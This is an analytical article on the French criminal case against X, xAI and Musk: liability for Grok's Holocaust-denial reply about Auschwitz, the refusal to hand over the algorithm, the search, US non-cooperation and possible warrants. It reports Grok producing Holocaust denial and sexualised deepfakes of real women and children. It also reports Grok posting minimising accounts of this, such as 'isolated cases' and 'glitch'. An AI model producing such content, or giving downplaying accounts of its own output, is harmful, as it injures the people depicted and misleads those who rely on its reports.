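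Under the 1982 law, a company's legal representative is normally the publication director of its online service. The director is the main offender only if the service fixed the message before communicating it to the public, a rule that originally separated recorded broadcasts from live ones. Grok writes and posts replies within seconds, and no human reads them first. A court could treat the finished text as fixed before X displayed it, or decide that the exchange was more like live speech. In the second case, the main offender would be the author or, if there is none, the "producer", a category that can include the creator of a website.

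The director has a defence for a user's message if they did not know about it before it appeared, or if they removed it promptly after learning of it. The Conseil constitutionnel has likewise ruled that a site's creator cannot be liable as producer merely because of a user's message they did not know about. Both protections refer to messages from internet users, so a court might refuse to extend them to the service's own chatbot. That would give prosecutors their best chance of holding an individual liable. But the Conseil reasoned that the law must not create an irrebuttable presumption of guilt, and this seems just as relevant to a manager who knew nothing of Grok's reply.

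Musk knew that Grok could go wrong. In July he had called it "too compliant to user prompts", and in May Grok had expressed scepticism about the figure of six million Jewish victims. But awareness of a general risk is probably not enough to prove intent. A message showing that Musk knew about the Auschwitz post and chose to leave it up would be much stronger evidence, as would an order to make Grok more sympathetic to Holocaust denial. No such message or order has become public.

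### What does "facilitated by" mean?

In its May 2026 list of suspected offences, the Parquet de Paris described this one as denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated by" the artificial intelligence Grok. The phrase does not appear in article 24 bis, and the Parquet did not explain it. The simplest explanation is that software cannot commit a crime in French law. Under this wording, Grok is the means of the offence, and the judges still have to identify a human offender.

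The prosecutors may also have used the phrase to hint at complicity. The penal code defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps in a way that "facilitated" an offence. The prosecutors could therefore be thinking of users who spread denial with Grok's help and of managers who knowingly made this possible. However, they used the word "complicity" for the images of minors but not for the Holocaust-denial posts. They may have wanted to keep both possibilities open until investigators knew more about how Grok worked and who controlled it.

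## How has X responded, and how far has the case gone?

X and xAI own most of the records that could answer the questions about the algorithm and Grok, and X refused the prosecutors' first request for them in July 2025. The prosecutors have since searched X's Paris offices, summoned its managers and handed the case to investigating judges. By early December 2026, there were no reports that the judges had decided whether to place anyone under formal investigation.

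### X refuses to hand over its algorithm

The prosecutors sent X a judicial request on 19 July 2025, ten days after bringing in the gendarmerie. X announced its refusal two days later, saying the French authorities wanted its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on users' posts. The prosecutors replied that they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel for sending it, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*. They also said they were not seeking private data, according to FBC News' *Paris prosecutors* (2025).

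The two accounts conflict. An expert could read the ranking rules in the code, but would need real posts and users' reactions to measure how those rules affect a feed. A request for the algorithm alone would therefore have been less intrusive than X claimed, but also less useful to the investigators.

X said it had a legal right to refuse the judicial request but did not specify which right. It may have meant that a suspect has the right not to incriminate itself, or that France should go through the American authorities to get records from an American company. ThePrint reported that ignoring a judicial request can lead to anything from a fine to a charge of obstruction. The prosecutors have not added an obstruction charge to their lists.

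X also objected to the experts. It named David Chavalarias, a mathematician, and Maziyar Panahi, a computer scientist, and accused both of "open hostility towards X". Both had been involved in HelloQuitteX, a project that helps people move from X to other networks, according to Courthouse News' *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025). Panahi denied taking part in the investigation and said his name had come up by mistake because he had earlier done research with Chavalarias. Chavalarias did not respond to Reuters, and the prosecutors did not answer the accusation of political bias.

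X had a point about Chavalarias, since someone who helps people leave a network is not an obvious choice as a neutral expert on it. That is a reason to appoint a different expert or let X's specialists check the results, but it doesn't justify withholding the algorithm from investigators altogether.

The French definition of an "organised group" is much wider than the "drug cartels or mafia groups" to which X said the label usually applied. X was right about the label's practical effect, though. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025) reported that prosecutors had authorised police to use searches, wiretaps and surveillance against Musk and X executives. There is no public evidence that police tapped anyone's phone.

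The US State Department took X's side. One of its bureaus complained that an "activist French prosecutor" had classified X as an "organized crime group", Firstpost reported. The complaint overstates the label, which describes how suspects allegedly committed an offence and does not classify the company as a criminal group.

### Sexual deepfakes and images of children

In late December 2025, users began prompting Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. After French lawmakers complained, prosecutors confirmed on 2 January 2026 that they had added the deepfakes to the case. *Courrier Emmanuel Macron*, a letter to the president from Green member of parliament Cyrielle Chatelain, gave a figure of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

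The number of criminal images could be much lower. The French deepfake offence covers sexual content that reproduces a person's image or words without consent, and a court might not consider every bikini picture sexual. The offence concerning minors requires an image to be pornographic, but it covers fabricated images as well as photographs, so X could not defend itself by showing that Grok had invented the scene.

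Grok posted that there had been "isolated cases" of users receiving images of minors "in minimal clothing", according to the POLITICO extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France prosecutors widen criminal investigation into X*. Like Grok's "glitch" explanation in November, this post is weak evidence, and minimal clothing is not necessarily pornographic, so prosecutors will need the images themselves.

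On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to Hendrix, later tests found that the restrictions did not fully work. The announcement may help X to show it was trying to comply, but it also suggests that the company could have restricted the tool earlier. It therefore matters when its managers learned of the problem. Musk reacted to the wave of images by posting one of himself in a bikini, which Chatelain took as support for the harassers. The post could equally have been a joke, but either way it suggests that he knew about the trend.

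The prosecutors' other evidence on child protection is the replacement of the detection tool SAFER and the 81.4% fall in X's reports, both of which predate the deepfakes. Such tools typically compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. If the new system recognised fewer of these images, reports would fall even if just as many were circulating.

Investigators could test this by running both tools on the same sample of files. They could also check whether reports about X from the police and child-protection groups fell at the same time. If those reports stayed level, the new system would be the likely cause. Even then, an internal warning that managers ignored would damage X much more than the percentage. X has responded in general terms, saying it "categorically denies any wrongdoing".

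### The search of 3 February 2026

The cybercrime prosecutors and the gendarmerie searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Europol, the EU's police agency, was present, but it can only support national forces and cannot search premises itself.

Neither side has published a list of what the investigators took. The office may not have held the most important evidence, because X is an American company and probably keeps most of its engineering records elsewhere. French law allows investigators to use computers on the premises to access data stored remotely, but international agreements limit what they can take if the data are abroad.

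The Parquet de Paris called its approach at this stage "constructive" and said it ultimately wanted X to comply with French law. It invited Musk and Yaccarino to explain their position and any changes they planned. This language is surprisingly mild for a case involving offences that carry ten years in prison. It suggests that the prosecutors might have been more lenient with a company that changed its practices. The mild language also made it easier to accuse them of using criminal law as a form of regulation, which the US government did two months later.

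On the same day, the office announced it was leaving X and would publish its news on LinkedIn and Instagram. It gave no reason in its press release about the search. Chatelain thought it wanted to set an example, but it may have been uncomfortable relying on a suspect to distribute its statements.

X's French lawyer, Kami Haeri, declined to comment at first. By the afternoon the company had called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and Musk had called it a "political attack". X also said that the investigation "circumvents due process" (Uren, 2026, *Musk Snubs French Authorities*). At this stage of a case, French investigators need the occupant's consent or a judge's authorisation for a search. In the statements quoted here, X does not identify a rule that the investigators broke.

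Hendrix doubts that the word "baseless" can be defended, because so much of the evidence is public. That argument is fair for Grok's posts and images, which millions of people could see, but less convincing for the algorithm, where the public evidence shows a bias without showing who intended it.

### The United States refuses to help

On 17 March, Brousse sent one alert to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, according to Noude, and another to the Justice Department. The prosecutors suspected that someone had staged the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. They pointed to the planned June 2026 stock market listing of the company formed by merging SpaceX and xAI, and said that X had been "clearly losing momentum", as the Associated Press reported in Petrequin (2026), *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"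 in spreading child abuse materials*.

This is the most speculative accusation the prosecutors have made. A scandal can attract users, and investors may value the attention, but this one also led to investigations in several countries, which usually make a company less attractive to investors. The prosecutors published no evidence that the scandal was planned, and their May list of offences does not include market manipulation. American authorities would have to bring any such case.

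In April, the US Justice Department refused French requests for help with the main investigation, according to a letter the Wall Street Journal obtained. The department accused France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also objected to being drawn into a "politically charged criminal proceeding". Musk welcomed the refusal, writing that "this needs to stop".

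The First Amendment argument is strong for Holocaust denial, which American law generally protects, and for the ranking of posts, which a US court might well treat as protected editorial choice. The argument is much weaker for sexual images of children, which are also a serious crime in the United States. Federal law has also banned publishing many sexual deepfakes since 2025. The department could have helped with the accusations about sexual images and refused the rest.

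The French judicial authorities did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the letter. Their general position, which the Parquet de Paris repeated in May, is that the case began with reports from others and aims to enforce the law and protect victims.

The American refusal to help probably hurts the accusations about the algorithm and Auschwitz most, because they depend heavily on the companies' internal records. Investigators will have to rely more on evidence from the Paris search, former employees and whatever X volunteers. The deepfakes are easier to investigate from France because Grok posted many of them publicly.

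### The missed interviews

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended the voluntary interviews in Paris on 20 April. Prosecutors told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that they had "taken note" of the absences, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026).

Uren thought there was no real chance that France would have arrested Musk, but would still have advised him to stay away. A suspect gains little by answering awkward questions when attendance is voluntary. But by not attending, Musk and Yaccarino gave up the chance to present their side and any planned changes while the prosecutors were still describing their own approach as constructive.

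The prosecutors had also summoned X employees as witnesses for the same week. How many attended and what they told investigators have not been made public. Even employees who never worked on the algorithm could be valuable witnesses, because they may know who at the company handled French complaints and who made the final decisions.

### What could a warrant do?

The prosecutors opened the judicial investigation on 6 May, just over two weeks after the missed interviews, and asked the judges to issue warrants if Musk, Yaccarino and the three companies ignored a new summons. They did not use the word "constructive" in their 7 May announcement, but they still wrote about bringing platforms into line with French law.

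An investigating judge can issue an arrest warrant for a suspect who lives abroad if the suspected offence carries a prison sentence. If the police cannot find the suspect, they send the judge a report of their search. The code of criminal procedure then treats the suspect as under formal investigation for the purpose of closing the investigation. The judge can therefore send the suspect to trial without questioning them, and a French court can try them in their absence.

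It is less clear how this would work for the three companies, which cannot be arrested. A judge would ordinarily summon a company's legal representative.

Outside France, the warrant's effect would depend on the country:

- In the rest of the European Union, France could use a European arrest warrant, which courts in other member states must normally carry out. For serious computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children, they do not check whether the conduct is also a crime in their own country. Musk would be taking a real risk by visiting Tesla's factory near Berlin.
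- In many other countries, France could ask Interpol for a red notice, a request to find and provisionally arrest someone. Each country decides what legal force to give it, and Interpol may not act in political cases. X would presumably argue that this is one.
- The United States does not arrest people on a red notice alone. France would have to request extradition, which generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the treaty does not oblige the United States to hand over its own citizens. A government that refused even to help with evidence is very unlikely to agree.

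A warrant would therefore restrict Musk's travel more than it would threaten him at home. It could be a bigger problem for Yaccarino, who faces the same request but no longer has X's resources.

### The comparison with Telegram

Police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, just after he got off his private jet at Le Bourget, near Paris. Judges placed him under formal investigation over alleged organised crime on the app. They also placed him under judicial supervision, which restricts a suspect's movements while the investigation continues. He denies guilt, according to Dawn's *Paris prosecutors ask police to join investigation of Musk's X*.

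Judges let Durov leave for Dubai in March 2025 and lifted his remaining travel restrictions that November. In April 2026 Petrequin still described him as facing preliminary charges, the usual English term for a formal investigation. More than two years after his arrest, there have been no reports of a trial. If Musk's case moves at a similar pace, a trial before 2028 seems unlikely.

Uren sees both cases as examples of a French strategy of pressuring executives personally. The strategy appeared to work on Telegram, which announced within a month of Durov's arrest that it would give the authorities some data on suspected offenders. But Durov is a French citizen and was in French custody, while Musk is an American with his government's support.

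Uren also argues that the accusations against Telegram were more serious, because large criminal markets operated on the app and the company was notorious for ignoring the authorities, whereas X enforces rules, if imperfectly. This is reasonable as a comparison of what users post, but Uren overlooks one way in which X's position is worse. Telegram's users supplied the illegal material themselves, while a tool built by Musk's own company generated the deepfakes.

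### Since May 2026

In late June the child-protection association e-Enfance (2026) announced that it was becoming a civil party, a status that lets victims and some associations take part in a criminal case and claim damages. Its complaint almost certainly concerns this case. It is "contre X", which in French can also mean against persons unknown, but it refers to an offence against an automated data-processing system by an organised group.

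The association could contribute useful evidence. It runs 3018, the French helpline for young victims of online abuse, and since November 2024 it has been a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise. Its records might show what it told X about particular images and how quickly X acted. Any such warning would help prosecutors prove that X knew about the images.

*La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) describes unconfirmed press reports from August that magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences rather than as a host. That could in theory lead to heavier penalties or even to blocking the network in France.

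In her September book, *Cybercombattante*, Brousse describes her struggle with Musk and writes that she has "far more to lose than to gain". Her call for a formal investigation had no legal effect because it repeated her office's request from May. But the timing was awkward, because French magistrates have a duty of restraint, and publishing a book about a suspect while judges are considering her office's request makes it easier for him to describe the case as a personal or political campaign. That would not by itself show that the evidence is weak, and the judges are independent of her.

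Political tensions rose in October, when the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders. Barrot warned of foreign interference in the French presidential election of April and May 2027, as AFP reported in Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). His speech was not part of the case, and ministers cannot give the judges orders. But any decision about Musk in the next few months would come during an election campaign, and X would surely point that out.

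As of early December, there were no reports that X had appealed, and it may not yet be able to. The main way to challenge a French investigation is to ask a higher court to annul unlawful steps, such as an improper search. On the defence side, only assisted witnesses and people under formal investigation can do this. If Musk stays away and the judges issue a warrant, he may still be unable to use this procedure, because French courts have tended to deny it to suspects who evade arrest.
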